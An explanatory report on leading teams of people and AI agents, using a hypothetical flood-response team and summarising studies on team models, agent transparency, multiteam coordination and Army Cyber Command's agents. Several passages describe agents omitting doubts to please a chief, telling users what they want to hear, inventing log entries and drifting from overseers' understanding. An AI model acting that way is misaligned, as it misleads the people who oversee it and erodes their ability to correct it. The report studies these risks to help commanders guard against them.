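Earlier research with one person and one AI agent found clearer benefits from team models. In *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, Walsh (2023) had 117 people complete 12 disaster-relief tasks on a 10-by-10 grid. The AI marked a block of nine squares that it predicted would contain the best place for a resource, and the person chose the final square.

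Walsh planted errors in the models that the people and the AI used. Purple squares marked evacuated areas and cost 25 points, but Walsh led some people to believe that these areas were densely populated and worth 50, which gave them a false task model. Some of those people also learned that the AI had the same information they did and was always accurate, which gave them a false team model. The others learned that the AI could be wrong and used a different value for purple squares, but not which value was right. One version of the AI lacked a model of the user. It did not take into account that people could not place anything on red hazard squares, so its advice was faulty in 6 of the 12 tasks.

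| What was wrong | Effect |
|---|---|
| The person misunderstood the task but knew the AI's limits | Score 12.8% lower |
| The person misunderstood the task and thought the AI was always right | Score 22.2% lower |
| The AI did not know which squares the person could not use | Score 5.3% lower (not significant), 8.3 seconds longer per task, 5.2 more clicks |

In *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023), people who misunderstood the task but knew the AI's limits largely made up for their misunderstanding over 12 tasks. People who knew the AI's limits could also make up for an AI that had no model of them, but only by spending more time and effort. When the AI had a correct model of the person but the person had a false model of the AI, the person put in little effort and the team did significantly worse than teams in which both had correct models of each other.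 People also reported less mental demand and effort when the AI had a model of them. So knowing the AI mainly protects the quality of a person's decisions, and the main benefit of the AI having a model of the person is that it saves time and work.

This result may differ from the results with two agents, where having a team model was associated with worse decisions, because the comparison groups differed. Walsh compared people who knew the AI's limits with people who had heard that it was infallible, whereas Narayanan and Feigh compared informed people with people who had heard nothing about the agents' faults. Someone who has heard nothing may stay alert, but someone who expects perfect advice has no reason to check it. The experiments also differ in the number of agents and the layout of the task. Researchers could test the explanation by giving three groups the same agents and telling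 one group the truth about them, another nothing, and the third that they never err.

The practical risk for a commander is that a supplier has oversold an agent. Narayanan and Feigh cite a 2019 experiment in which a system's stated accuracy still affected people's trust after they had seen it perform well, but had almost no effect once they had seen it perform badly. A commander can therefore go on believing a false claim until the agent's first serious failure, which may be too late in a flood.

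### Why experience can teach the wrong lesson

A commander could try to learn an agent's weaknesses by working with it, but this is difficult when results arrive late and several agents have contributed to them. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) shows this in an experiment where 26 people commanded an aircraft carrier group in a naval game. One AI agent recommended how many of five aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Participants decided once a minute for up to seven minutes. An aircraft stayed active for at most two minutes and could not fly again, so sending too many early left the carrier exposed later.

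Participants changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones, but often failed to identify the decisions that caused a bad result. They tended to blame one of the two agents and then revised decisions that had little to do with the failure. Every participant had two agents and delayed results, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having two agents from the effect of the delay.

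If the search agent misses a street at 2:00 and people there are still waiting for a boat at 6:00, the flood team's chief may wrongly blame the boat agent because the failure became visible in its work. Because the agents are software, the team can later replay the afternoon in a simulator, correcting one agent's output at a time. If the boats arrive in time once the search agent's report is corrected, the chief knows that the search agent needs attention. The replay is only as reliable as the simulator, but it is better evidence than a memory of which agent was involved last.

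People also tend to simplify what they learn. In another of Walsh and Feigh's experiments, participants sorted an AI's performance into a few categories, overrating an AI that did well and underrating one that did badly. A commander who thinks of the truck agent as "good" will miss that it plans well in daylight but badly on flooded rural roads. A separate record for each kind of task and set of conditions is more useful.

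A leader's trust in an agent depends on its integrity as well as its ability. Purdue University's *New Paper on Leaders' Trust in HAT Presented at CHI 2026* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chung and Yang in which a human leader directed one human and two AI subordinates in a block-moving task. This mix of people and agents under one leader is closer to the flood team than most experimental teams are. Leaders' trust in the human subordinate stayed stable. Their trust in agents fell when the agents had low ability and fell further when they had low integrity. Leaders gave people a basic level of trust because people can adapt, but judged agents mainly on efficiency and obedience.

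This makes sense if low ability is easier to plan around. A chief can give a slow agent easier jobs, but an agent that departs from its instructions may do so on any job. The difference in how leaders treat people and agents is harder to justify. A human chief can also misjudge a flood, and some agents can adapt, so a commander should look at the records of both people and agents.

### What an agent can show its commander

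A commander can get information about an agent from the agent itself while it works, instead of relying on training or experience. Researchers call this agent transparency. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) traces the most influential account to Chen and colleagues, who proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model in 2014. They based it partly on Endsley's three levels of awareness, so that each level of information from the agent supports one level of the person's understanding.

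The truck agent could apply the model as follows. The last row is an addition from the highest transparency level of a similar model, described in *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (2024).

| What the agent shows | Example |
|---|---|
| Its goal and current action | "I am sending four trucks of water to the sports hall by the south road." |
| Its reasons | "The bridge is closed, and the south road is the shortest route that avoids moving water." |
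| The outcome it expects | "The trucks will arrive at 4:00, half an hour before the first evacuees." |
| Its uncertainty | "The last report on the south road is 50 minutes old. If the road has flooded, the trucks will arrive at 5:15." |

With only the first row, the supplies chief can follow the trucks but cannot judge the plan. The third row shows that the plan meets the commander's intent, and the fourth shows that the chief needs a fresh report on the road.

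Experiments suggest that such information can help, though not always. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and task performance but not mental workload. The workload finding matters because an obvious objection to transparency is that it gives a busy person more to read.

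An agent can also show the conditions it based its advice on without explaining its internal workings. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh had 90 people decide whether to go ahead with a simulated landing on Mars. Some saw the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle the AI had used, and others saw only charts of the proposed flight path. Everyone made an initial decision, saw the AI's decision and then made a final choice.

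Before they knew the AI's decision, people who had seen the conditions agreed with it about 80–95% of the time, compared with 60–85% for the others. After they saw its decision, all groups agreed with it about 90% of the time, so those who had not seen the conditions reached that level by changing their minds to match the AI. A commander who looks only at final decisions could not tell these groups apart, which is another reason to have chiefs write down their own view before they consult an agent.

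The AI in this experiment was always right, so agreeing with it was the way to succeed. The experiment therefore cannot show whether seeing the conditions would have helped people catch a mistake. Parakh, Bowers and Feigh note in *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust* that transparency has sometimes made people rely on AI too much and sometimes too little.

An agent's uncertainty is particularly easy to misread. In Parakh and Feigh's naval game, some participants saw a confidence score based on the probability that the agent's trained policy gave to its chosen action. Such a score measures how strongly the policy favors an action, not how likely the action is to work. A badly trained agent can assign a high probability to a bad move. Before using an agent's confidence, a commander should check it against the agent's record. About 80% of the forecasts to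 which the agent gave an 80% chance should have come true.

### When a correct team model goes out of date

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that it is no longer safe to assume an agent will stay the same long enough for someone to learn about it. Everything so far has relied on that assumption. Older AI systems usually produced one kind of output under rules that changed only when a person changed them. Agents built on large language models can plan over many steps, use tools, delegate work and revise their plans along the way. Lou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that these abilities create. The remedies in the table build on theirs and apply them to the flood team.

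| Kind of uncertainty | What can change | Example | What a commander can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The agent's steps during a task | The truck agent starts by avoiding one closed road and ends by moving half the trucks to another district | Specify which steps need new approval |
| Epistemic | How well evidence supports a particular output | The search agent reports that a street is empty, but its image shows only half the street | Ask for the evidence behind any claim on which the plan depends, and check it with an independent source |
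| Regime | The abilities, limits and objectives that govern the agent from one task to the next | An overnight update makes the stock agent's forecasts less cautious | Avoid updates during an operation, require notice of any change, and repeat the same tests after it |

For trajectory uncertainty, Lou and colleagues recommend that an agent stop for a person to reauthorise it before it extends a plan beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to other systems. They also advise organisations to monitor these intermediate commitments instead of waiting for the final result. By the time the supplies chief sees that trucks are missing from one district, it may be impossible to bring them back.

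Too many stopping points would bring back the delays that commander's intent is supposed to avoid, and an agent that lost its radio link would be stuck at the next one, so it makes sense to reserve them for steps that are hard to undo. For example, the truck agent could change a route freely but would need approval to use the last reserve of diesel.

Epistemic uncertainty affects every output, even when the agent's plan and rules have not changed. A language model can write equally fluently from good or poor evidence, so a commander can't judge a report's reliability by its tone. The same applies to the model's explanations, which it generates too. The search agent should therefore attach the image its report is based on, with the time and the area covered, so that the rescue chief can see that half of the street is missing.

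Regime uncertainty threatens the team model most directly. Lou and colleagues use the term "corrective obsolescence" for cases where an agent's behaviour changes after people have learned to correct for it. Suppose the stock agent has always forecast 1,000 litres of water for a shelter that uses 800, so the supplies chief has learned to subtract a fifth. After an update, the agent correctly forecasts 800 litres, but the chief still subtracts a fifth and sends 640, which leaves the shelter 160 litres short. The chief's correction was accurate before the update, but applying it to the improved forecast leads to a worse decision than either the chief or the agent would have made alone.

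An agent can also change in response to its users. Lou and colleagues point out that agents increasingly build models of their users' preferences and adapt to them. If the rescue chief approves short reports quickly and questions long ones, an agent that learns from this may start to leave out its doubts. The chief then sees fewer problems and approves the reports even faster. Repeated contact, which usually helps human teammates understand each other, would here hide a growing gap in understanding.

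Lou and colleagues' most serious warning is about "oversight decoupling", in which people and an agent may agree about the current situation even though the people have lost track of how the agent makes its decisions. The supplies chief and the truck agent might agree on every road closure, delivery and fuel level. But if the agent has begun to prioritize arriving on time over carrying full loads, the chief may not find out until a shelter runs short. Both would score perfectly on a test of shared awareness that covered only present facts.

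To detect this, the commander has to compare what people and agents expect to happen and what they would give up first. Lou and colleagues call agreement on both "projection congruence" and recommend comparing the range of outcomes each side expects instead of a single forecast. For example, the supplies chief and the truck agent may both think the bridge will most likely close at 6:00. But if the chief estimates a 10% chance that it will close before 5:00 and the agent estimates 40%, they will still disagree about whether to send a convoy at 4:30. The chief can find this difference by asking the agent for its estimate before each major decision.

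Lou and colleagues make a theoretical argument without an experiment, so their paper does not show how often these failures occur or how well the remedies work. They also analyze only one person working with one agent, and note that further problems may arise when several agents interact. In the flood team, for example, an update to the search agent could change which streets it reports first, which could change the boat agent's routes even though nobody has altered the boat agent.

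The flood commander directs the agents only through the two chiefs and has no time to study all four. Each chief needs to know the agents in their own section in detail. The commander needs to hear about anything that could affect both sections, such as a forecast that several agents depend on, a recent update, or a decision that a chief has started to leave to an agent. A chief may not think to report such a decision, because once the agent handles it without trouble, it soon stops seeming like a decision.

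## How does a commander coordinate members with different goals and responsibilities?

Well-informed subordinates can still want incompatible things. Suppose both flood chiefs claim the last of the diesel, the rescue chief for boats and the supplies chief for trucks. Their dispute could have any of three causes:

| Cause | Example | What the commander can do |
|---|---|---|
| Different information | The rescue chief has an old report of 900 litres, enough for both sections. The supplies chief knows that only 600 are left. | Give both chiefs the latest reading |
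| Different measures of success | Both know that 600 litres are left, but one counts people rescued and the other counts people fed. | Say how much each result matters |
| Unclear authority | Each chief believes that allocating diesel is his or her own job. | Say who decides |

A better display can only remove differences in information, and it cannot do even that for agents in dissonance, because they interpret the same display differently. If the chiefs measure success differently, they will still disagree about how to use the fuel when they have a live gauge. If authority is unclear, both chiefs can read the same gauge and then send the truck agent conflicting orders. A shared map of fuel stocks would not have settled the dispute at the Walham substation either, because that dispute was about priority and authority.

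To find the cause, the commander can ask each chief how much diesel is left, what their section would achieve with it, and who should allocate it.

### Choosing one site for food and power

When specialists measure success differently, the commander may never hear of the best option. Suppose a commander can send a truck carrying food and a generator to only one of three sites. One AI agent scores each site from 0 to 100 for distributing food, and another scores it for supplying power. Both agents' scores are correct.

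| Site | Food | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 75 | 70 | 145 |

The food agent recommends A and the power agent recommends B. C has the highest total, but it is neither agent's first choice, so neither recommends it. A commander who receives only the recommendations will choose between A and B, or waste time looking for a mistake that neither agent made.

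If each agent scored the other's proposal, the commander would learn that B beats A by 140 to 130 but still would not hear of C. Asking for second choices works better, since both agents would name C. But a site can be second on both lists and still have the lowest total, as C would if it scored 61 for food and 41 for power, a total of 102.

To be sure of finding the best site, the commander needs both agents' scores for every site. The scores also have to be comparable. Adding them up makes little sense if ten points for food mean 100 more people fed, while ten points for power mean 300 more people with heating. The commander also has to decide how much food and power matter.

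Let *w* be the weight on food, and 1 − *w* the weight on power. The weighted scores are then:

- A: 90*w* + 40(1 − *w*) = 40 + 50*w*
- B: 60*w* + 80(1 − *w*) = 80 − 20*w*
- C: 75*w* + 70(1 − *w*) = 70 + 5*w*

C beats B when *w* is above 0.4, and beats A when *w* is below about 0.67.

| Weight on food | A | B | C | Best site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55 | 74 | 71.5 | B |
| 50% | 65 | 70 | 72.5 | C |
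| 80% | 80 | 64 | 74 | A |

C is best at any weight between 40% and 67%, so the commander doesn't need an exact figure. The agents cannot work out the weight from their data, because it depends on what the commander wants to achieve. But if the commander gives both agents the weight and lets them see each other's scores, either can propose C without further help.

The loss from missing C is small in this example, at most about 4.3 points. It grows when the specialists' favourites are more one-sided. If A were useless for power and B useless for food, C would beat the better of them by 27.5 points with equal weights on food and power.

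Commanders may find an order of priority easier to state than weights. The Australian Defence Force's doctrine book *Command* (2024) gives one for a commander's own conflicting duties. On operations, the mission generally comes first, then personnel, then resources. In training, the order is generally personnel, resources, then the mission. Subordinates therefore need to know which order applies.

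A strict order of priority never selects a compromise. "Food first" leads to A, and "power first" leads to B. A minimum standard avoids this problem. If the commander asks for a power score of at least 65 and then as much food as possible, the rule excludes A and ranks C above B.

### Leading several teams at once

The flood team's two sections have the same problem on a larger scale. Each is a team with its own goal, and both serve the commander's goal. Psychologists call this a multiteam system, meaning two or more teams that depend directly on each other to reach a common goal. Firefighters, an ambulance crew and a surgical team form one when they try to save the same patient. Every team can succeed at its own task while the system as a whole fails. For example, the boats might quickly bring eighty people to a shelter that the trucks have properly stocked for forty.

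DeChurch and Marks (2006), in *Leadership in Multiteam Systems*, tested whether training helps leaders prevent this. They divided 384 undergraduates into 64 systems, each with a two-person air team, a two-person ground team and two leaders. Each team flew a simulated F-22 fighter, but the air team could hit only targets in the air and the ground team only targets on the ground. Each of the four enemy bases had both kinds of target, so neither team could clear a base alone. The leaders could watch both teams' screens and talk to the crews, but could not fly or fire.

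DeChurch and Marks varied two kinds of training:

- **Planning.** Leaders learned to specify the order and timing of the two teams' actions. If an enemy plane was guarding tanks, for example, the ground team had to slow down and fly low until the air team had destroyed the plane.
- **Coordination.** Leaders learned to tell each team during the mission what the other was doing, when that affected its work.

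Leaders in the control groups received similar training without the parts about how the teams should work together. Experts then rated how well the teams coordinated with each other, and an experimenter scored how often they acted in the right sequence. The averages were as follows:

| Leaders' training | Experts' rating (1–5) | Correct sequence (0–16) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.46 | 8.94 |
| Coordination only | 2.52 | 9.67 |
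| Planning only | 3.03 | 9.56 |
| Both | 3.75 | 11.88 |

Planning training had the clearer effect, accounting for 20% of the variation in the experts' ratings. Its effect on the sequence of actions was just short of statistical significance. Coordination training significantly improved the sequence but not the ratings, and its effect was not significant when DeChurch and Marks tested both measures together. Systems whose leaders had both kinds of training did best, but the data do not show that either kind made the other more effective. Neither kind changed how well members worked together within their own team.

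The training's effect on winning battles is less certain. Systems with better coordination between teams destroyed more bases (correlations of 0.45 with the experts' ratings and 0.63 with the sequence score). However, the sequence score partly overlaps with the outcome, because a crew that loses its aircraft early can neither follow the sequence nor destroy the base. The training itself did not correlate significantly with the number of bases destroyed (0.03 for planning and 0.22 for coordination). In *Teams leading teams*, the dissertation behind the paper, DeChurch (2002) also found that coordination training improved coordination between teams but not performance.

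The scores show that a system can fall short even when its teams do well. On average, the air and ground teams earned 73% and 70% of their own possible points, but the systems cleared only 1.84 of the four bases, or 46%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which gave no credit for a partly destroyed base. A commander's goal is often just as strict. For example, a shelter with beds but no water cannot take anyone for the night.

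Subordinates may not notice when a leader has planned well. Experts gave higher ratings to leaders trained in planning, but the crews did not. A commander therefore can't judge a plan for two sections by whether they praise it.

Murase et al. (2014) reanalysed the data and found that leaders who accurately understood how the teams needed to interact passed this understanding on when they talked about strategy, and that teams with a more accurate understanding coordinated better. This suggests that a plan should explain how the sections depend on each other. The flood commander could give both chiefs the same explanation instead of separate deadlines: evacuees will reach the sports hall from 4:30, so the trucks must unload before then, and the boats must wait if the trucks are late.

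Armies check such connections in back briefs, where subordinates explain their plans to the commander. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, say a back brief should cover resources, timing and coordination with neighbouring units. If both chiefs brief in the same room, the supplies chief can notice that the rescue plan uses diesel the trucks need. Madison and colleagues cite the Battle of Nasiriyah in 2003 as a warning. Units relied on radio without face-to-face briefings and misunderstood each other, and an American aircraft attacked a Marine unit by mistake.

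All of DeChurch and Marks's participants were people, two leaders shared the command, and all six members could talk to one another by headset. A single commander who reaches AI agents only through two chiefs has fewer chances to notice that the sections are losing coordination.

### Who decides, who must know and who answers for the result

Under the Australian doctrine, a commander has responsibility (the duty to do a job to an accepted standard), authority (the right and power to judge, act or command) and accountability (the acceptance of the outcome). The doctrine distinguishes these from what a commander does, which is make decisions and lead.

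A commander can delegate certain decisions to subordinates but remains accountable for the mission, the people and the use of resources. Under the doctrine, this accountability extends even to events the commander did not know about or cause. After a failed raid in Yemen in 2017, for example, the head of US Central Command publicly accepted responsibility for the loss of a serviceman and for the civilian casualties. Criminal liability is narrower. Under Australian law, commanders are liable for a subordinate's war crime if they knew about it or were reckless about whether it was happening, and failed to take reasonable steps.

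Hepworth and colleagues describe command structures in terms of decision rights. In a centralised structure, one person or a few people hold the right to decide, while a decentralised structure spreads it among the members. Most armed forces mix the two. The flood commander could do the same:

| Decision | Who decides | Who must know | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route of one truck | Truck agent | Supplies chief | Supplies chief |
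| Which streets the boats clear first | Rescue chief | Commander, search agent, boat agent | Rescue chief |
| Which shelter takes the evacuees | Commander, or both chiefs together if they cannot reach the commander | Boat agent, stock agent, truck agent | Commander |
| Use of the last diesel reserve | Commander | Both chiefs, stock agent | Commander |

The commander also answers to his or her own superiors for every row. No AI agent appears in the last column, because an agent cannot answer for the decisions it makes. The Australian Defence Force calls technology "neither responsible nor accountable for its outputs". If the truck agent picks a bad route, the supplies chief has to explain why the agent had the authority to choose it and what checks were in place.

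If nobody has the authority to allocate the diesel, it may sit in the tank while both sections wait. If both chiefs can give orders to the truck agent, it may follow whichever order came last. The Australian Defence Force prevents overlapping authority through unity of command, under which two commanders never hold the same authority over the same force at the same time. In the flood team, the rescue chief could ask the truck agent for help, but only the supplies chief could order it to change its work.

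The commander doesn't have to settle every dispute. The Australian doctrine encourages subordinate commanders to work together directly, because they often understand the local problem better and can solve it faster. The flood commander could let the chiefs settle disputes themselves, but require them to refer any dispute that lasts more than ten minutes or affects the diesel reserve.

### Work roles for AI agents at US Army Cyber Command

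US Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the Army's computer networks, has begun to divide authority between people and AI agents in this way. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build and train agents. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026), the agents fill existing work roles, such as developer, data engineer and host analyst. By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements", and agents were searching the Defense Department's network daily for threats.

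AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), an account of a panel at a military technology conference, describes how an agent starts work. The agent receives a work role and a job qualification record, and trains to the same standard as a person. It then carries out a mission while a person watches. If it makes a mistake, its trainers show it how to do the task correctly, and it retrains.

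People keep the authority to accept risk. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in August that its leaders met daily to set the agents' limits and to decide whether a person or an agent should be accountable for each risk, and at that time they always chose a person.

The command has since planned to give agents more work. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that by October the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. The agents train in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before working on the Army's network, and the command gradually loosens their limits. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) adds that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, although people were still overseeing all of the work.

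Giving agents familiar roles helps build shared awareness because human colleagues already know what a host analyst does and what to expect from one. But a qualification designed for people may miss faults that people rarely have. For example, an agent built on a language model might pass the host analyst test and still invent an entry in a computer log, which a human analyst who passed is unlikely to do. The agents' qualification record should therefore include tests for such faults.

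Speed is a harder problem. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, a daily check-in would cover work that would take a person about three months. Someone could formally accept the risk after examining only a small part of what the agent did.

Eubank also said that none of the agents had strayed beyond its limits. This is encouraging, but it is the command's assessment of its own programme. The limits may be harder to keep in attacks than in defence, because an agent inside an enemy network may lose contact and be unable to ask a person about each new risk. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reports on documents that show the military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries.

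### Agents that track their teammates' intentions

When authority is clear, members know who decides, but they also need to know which news matters to whom. One proposal is to build agents that track what their teammates are trying to do. Howard and Cambria (2013), in *Intention awareness*, argue that situational awareness systems focus on quantities such as position and speed, which leave a lot of uncertainty when people control events. They expect that systems that also track intentions would give people less information to process without making them less effective.

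Suppose the truck agent learns that the water for a shelter will be an hour late. If it knows that the boat agent intends to land eighty people there in half an hour, it can immediately warn the boat agent and both chiefs, whereas knowing only the boats' positions would give it no reason to tell the boat agent. It also doesn't have to tell the search agent, since the delay doesn't affect which streets need searching.

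van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, included this idea in a software layer that developers can add to an existing autonomous system. The layer decides whether a piece of information is relevant to a person, given the task and the person's current state. It also supports work agreements, such as limits that people place on what an agent may do. The researchers built a prototype in which a person directs a swarm of simulated surveillance drones around a small military base. The drones normally plan their own flights and choose what to report, and the base commander takes over when they find something unusual.

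The prototype is a proof of concept, so it shows that such a system is possible but not that it improves decisions. Some experimental evidence comes from software-only teams. *An Intention-Aware Agent Framework for Multi-Agent Decentralized Partially Observable Environments* describes agents that had to move objects together in a simple simulated task, with each agent seeing only part of it. Agents that estimated one another's intentions learned the best strategies faster and more stably than similar agents that did not.

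Those agents were collaborating on one task, so the result may not apply to specialists with different measures of success. In the choice between three sites, knowing only that the food agent intended to choose A would not give the power agent a reason to propose C. It would also need the food agent's other scores and the commander's weights.

A wrong guess about intentions can also do harm. If the truck agent assumes that the boats are still heading for the school, it may not warn them about a problem at the sports hall. Software agents can avoid much of this by publishing their plans, and the Goal Terrain display that Carraway and colleagues propose would give them a place to do so. People's plans are harder to know, so an agent should ask the chief when a wrong guess could do serious harm.

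### Roles that are specified but flexible

*Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends Endsley's account of team awareness with two ideas about roles. A team needs role specification, which means giving each member a defined role that suits the member's expertise or the task, so that everyone knows who does what. It also needs role fluidity, which means letting members adapt or exchange roles so that work continues when a member fails or the situation changes.

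Lou, Lu and colleagues also describe two ways AI agents complicate this. Agents can flatten a hierarchy by spreading expertise, so a junior member with a good agent may know more than the chief. Agents may also be more compliant than people in a conflict and tell users what they want to hear. An agent that yields too easily hides a real difference from the commander. If the food agent agrees to B as soon as the power agent objects, the commander sees a unanimous recommendation and has no reason to look for C. As with the two chiefs, the commander should collect both agents' scores before the agents discuss the choice.

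Their paper is a review and a research agenda, so it does not establish how much fluidity a team should allow. Army Cyber Command specifies roles closely at first and loosens the limits later, which is cautious but leaves less room to improvise. A commander can get some flexibility without confusion by letting members take over each other's tasks more freely than each other's authority. For example, the boat agent's role could state that it plans boat routes, reports to the rescue chief and may take over the search agent's work if the search agent fails. If the search agent needed the rescue chief's approval to declare a street empty, the boat agent would need it too.

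## How does a commander change the team when the task changes?

Dividing the flood team into rescue and supplies works as long as boats and trucks can reach the whole town. Suppose that at 5:00 the operator of an upstream dam warns that it may have to release water at 9:00. The bridge closed two hours ago, so trucks are using another road as a detour. A release would flood that road and make the river too fast for boats to cross, leaving each bank with only the boats and trucks it already had.

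The commander can change who does what, how much an agent may do without being asked, who talks to whom, and how often the commander intervenes. Each change reduces the team's awareness somewhat, because members stop following some things or take on things they know little about.

| Change | What the commander orders | Awareness lost | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does what | The rescue chief takes charge of the north bank and the supplies chief of the south bank | The rescue chief doesn't know the trucks' loads, and the supplies chief doesn't know where people are stranded | The chiefs brief each other for ten minutes before handing over |
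| How much an agent may do unasked | The truck agent may reroute trucks without approval | The chiefs no longer know where each truck is | The agent reports any change that moves an arrival by more than 15 minutes |
| Who talks to whom | Agents on the same bank exchange news directly, and send the other bank only what affects it | Each bank hears less about the other | Both banks use one list of stranded households that shows who is dealing with each |
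| How often the commander intervenes | The commander updates both chiefs every 15 minutes instead of every hour | The chiefs have less time to watch their own banks and may defer to the commander's picture | The commander keeps updates short and asks what contradicts them |

This reorganisation would put the truck agent under two chiefs, which breaks unity of command. Because the agent is software, the team can run a copy for each bank. Each copy starts with everything in the original's stored map, whereas a person taking over half the trucks would have to learn about them. The two maps will diverge as the copies receive different reports, so the chiefs have to agree which trucks belong to which bank. Copying all four agents would also double the number each chief directs, which may exceed the chief's fan-out, the number one person can direct at once without leaving any idle.

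Making the changes in stages is safer. A rescue chief who has just taken over trucks doesn't know how the truck agent plans, and will struggle to spot a bad route if the agent gains the freedom to reroute at the same time. The chief could approve every route for the first half hour and then give the agent more freedom.

### Organising by type of work or by area

After the dam warning, the commander would move the flood team from a functional structure, organised by type of work, to a divisional one, organised by area. The usual rule is that functional teams do better when the task is predictable and divisional teams when it is uncertain. Specialists are efficient and rarely have to discuss who does what, but they cannot easily help each other when one type of work piles up.

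Gao, Cummings and Solovey tested the rule in *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams* with ten teams of three operators. Each operator controlled three simulated vehicles in a search-and-rescue mission. When an unknown contact appeared, a scout vehicle had to identify it. A rescue vehicle then dropped aid if the contact was friendly, or a tactical vehicle attacked it if it was a threat. Each operator controlled all three vehicles of one type in functional teams, and one vehicle of each type in divisional teams. Sixteen contacts appeared in each session, either one every 30 seconds or in two bursts.

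Functional teams dealt with contacts faster overall and did particularly well when contacts arrived steadily, but divisional teams coped better with the bursts. This fits the rule, but it also shows that a structure that handles uncertainty well can still be slower overall.

Experiments with military officers seem to point the other way. They were part of Adaptive Architectures for Command and Control, a US Navy-funded research programme in which six-person teams usually played the commanders of a joint military force. *Assessments of Simulated Performance of Alternative Architectures for Command and Control* (Hocevar, Kemple and colleagues, 1999) used 54 officers to compare a traditional functional structure with structures designed by a computer model. One of the computer-designed structures was a six-person divisional structure that gave each commander most of the forces needed for their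 planned tasks. *Autonomous vs. Interdependent Structures* (Hocevar, 2000) repeated that comparison with 36 officers and added unrehearsed surprises, such as a trawler laying mines in a shipping lane.

| Measure (higher is better) | Functional | Divisional |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on planned tasks, 1999 | 84.0% | 91.3% |
| Points for destroying missile sites that appeared without warning, 1999 | 289 | 219 |
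| Accuracy on planned tasks, 2000 | 92.6% | 96.7% |
| Accuracy on surprise tasks, 2000 | 90.8% | 86.0% |

Only the first difference has much statistical support, but both times the divisional structure did better on planned tasks and the functional structure did better on surprises.

These results can be reconciled with those of Gao and colleagues if the effect of team structure depends on whether one member can handle a surprise alone. In Gao's divisional teams, any operator could deal with any contact from start to finish. Each of Hocevar's surprises needed forces from at least two or three commanders, and the functional teams had practised combining forces, using an average of 2.28 commanders on each major planned task, compared with 1.52 in the divisional structure. So when the flood commander expects surprises, it helps to consider whether they will affect one bank, as a collapsed house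 would, or require both, as would a power cut that stops the pumps on both sides.

Practice had a clearer effect than structure. Between the first and second runs of the 2000 experiment, the average time for defensive tasks that needed several commanders fell from 479 to 279 seconds. Hocevar also suggests that a change in communication may have narrowed the gap between the structures. The 1999 teams had split most of their communication between two networks, but in 2000 everyone shared one and could hear the whole operation. A commander who divides the team by bank can therefore keep some of the benefits of working together by leaving both chiefs on one channel and rehearsing a task that needs both.

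### Preventing duplicated work

When several members can do the same job, they need to know who has taken it. Gao and colleagues found that their divisional teams sent two vehicles to one contact about 17 times per session, compared with about 10 in functional teams. Divisional operators also tried to start the same job at a contact an average of 3.4 times per session, which never happened in functional teams.

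In one team's log, an operator called Charlie assigned vehicles to four contacts in turn, but teammates had already claimed all of them. Meanwhile, Charlie's three vehicles were all idle and another contact had no vehicle. The teams had no appointed leader, so operators had to settle such conflicts by text message. In one case, Charlie told Bravo, who was closer, to take a contact and sent Alpha to another. A commander could have done this from the start, so a team with a clear leader might duplicate less work.

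Gao and colleagues then tested whether a better display would help. They had 24 divisional teams work with four versions of the map. One version made a contact's icon small and white once somebody had assigned a vehicle to it, another listed the contacts that had no vehicle assigned, a third did both, and the basic version did neither.

| Display | Average time to deal with a contact | Messages per session | Self-rated workload (out of 100) |
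|---|---|---|---|
| Basic map | 292 seconds | 13.8 | 49.8 |
| Changed icons | 277 seconds | 5.8 | 47.8 |
| List of unclaimed contacts | 262 seconds | 5.2 | 47.5 |
| Both | 242 seconds | 5.0 | 45.9 |

With both aids, teams were 17% faster and sent less than half as many messages. Messages reporting what the sender was doing or about to do fell the most. The changed icons did the most to prevent duplicated work, and the list helped operators notice contacts that everyone had forgotten. The experiment had no functional teams, so it cannot show whether a divisional team with these aids would outperform a functional one.

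The aids worked by sharing one fact, whether somebody had claimed a contact. Sharing more can make a team perform worse. Gao and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Bolstad and Endsley in which a simplified shared display improved performance, but complete copies of teammates' displays reduced it and raised workload. For the flood team, a shared list of stranded households showing who has claimed each one would be more useful than sending each chief the other's whole map.

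### Why teams keep a structure that no longer fits

A commander first has to notice that the team's structure no longer suits the task. In a 2003 experiment from the same Navy-funded programme, teams whose structure did not fit the mission performed worse, reported heavier workloads and communicated more. A steady rise in messages between the flood team's sections could therefore be an early sign that too many tasks need both chiefs.

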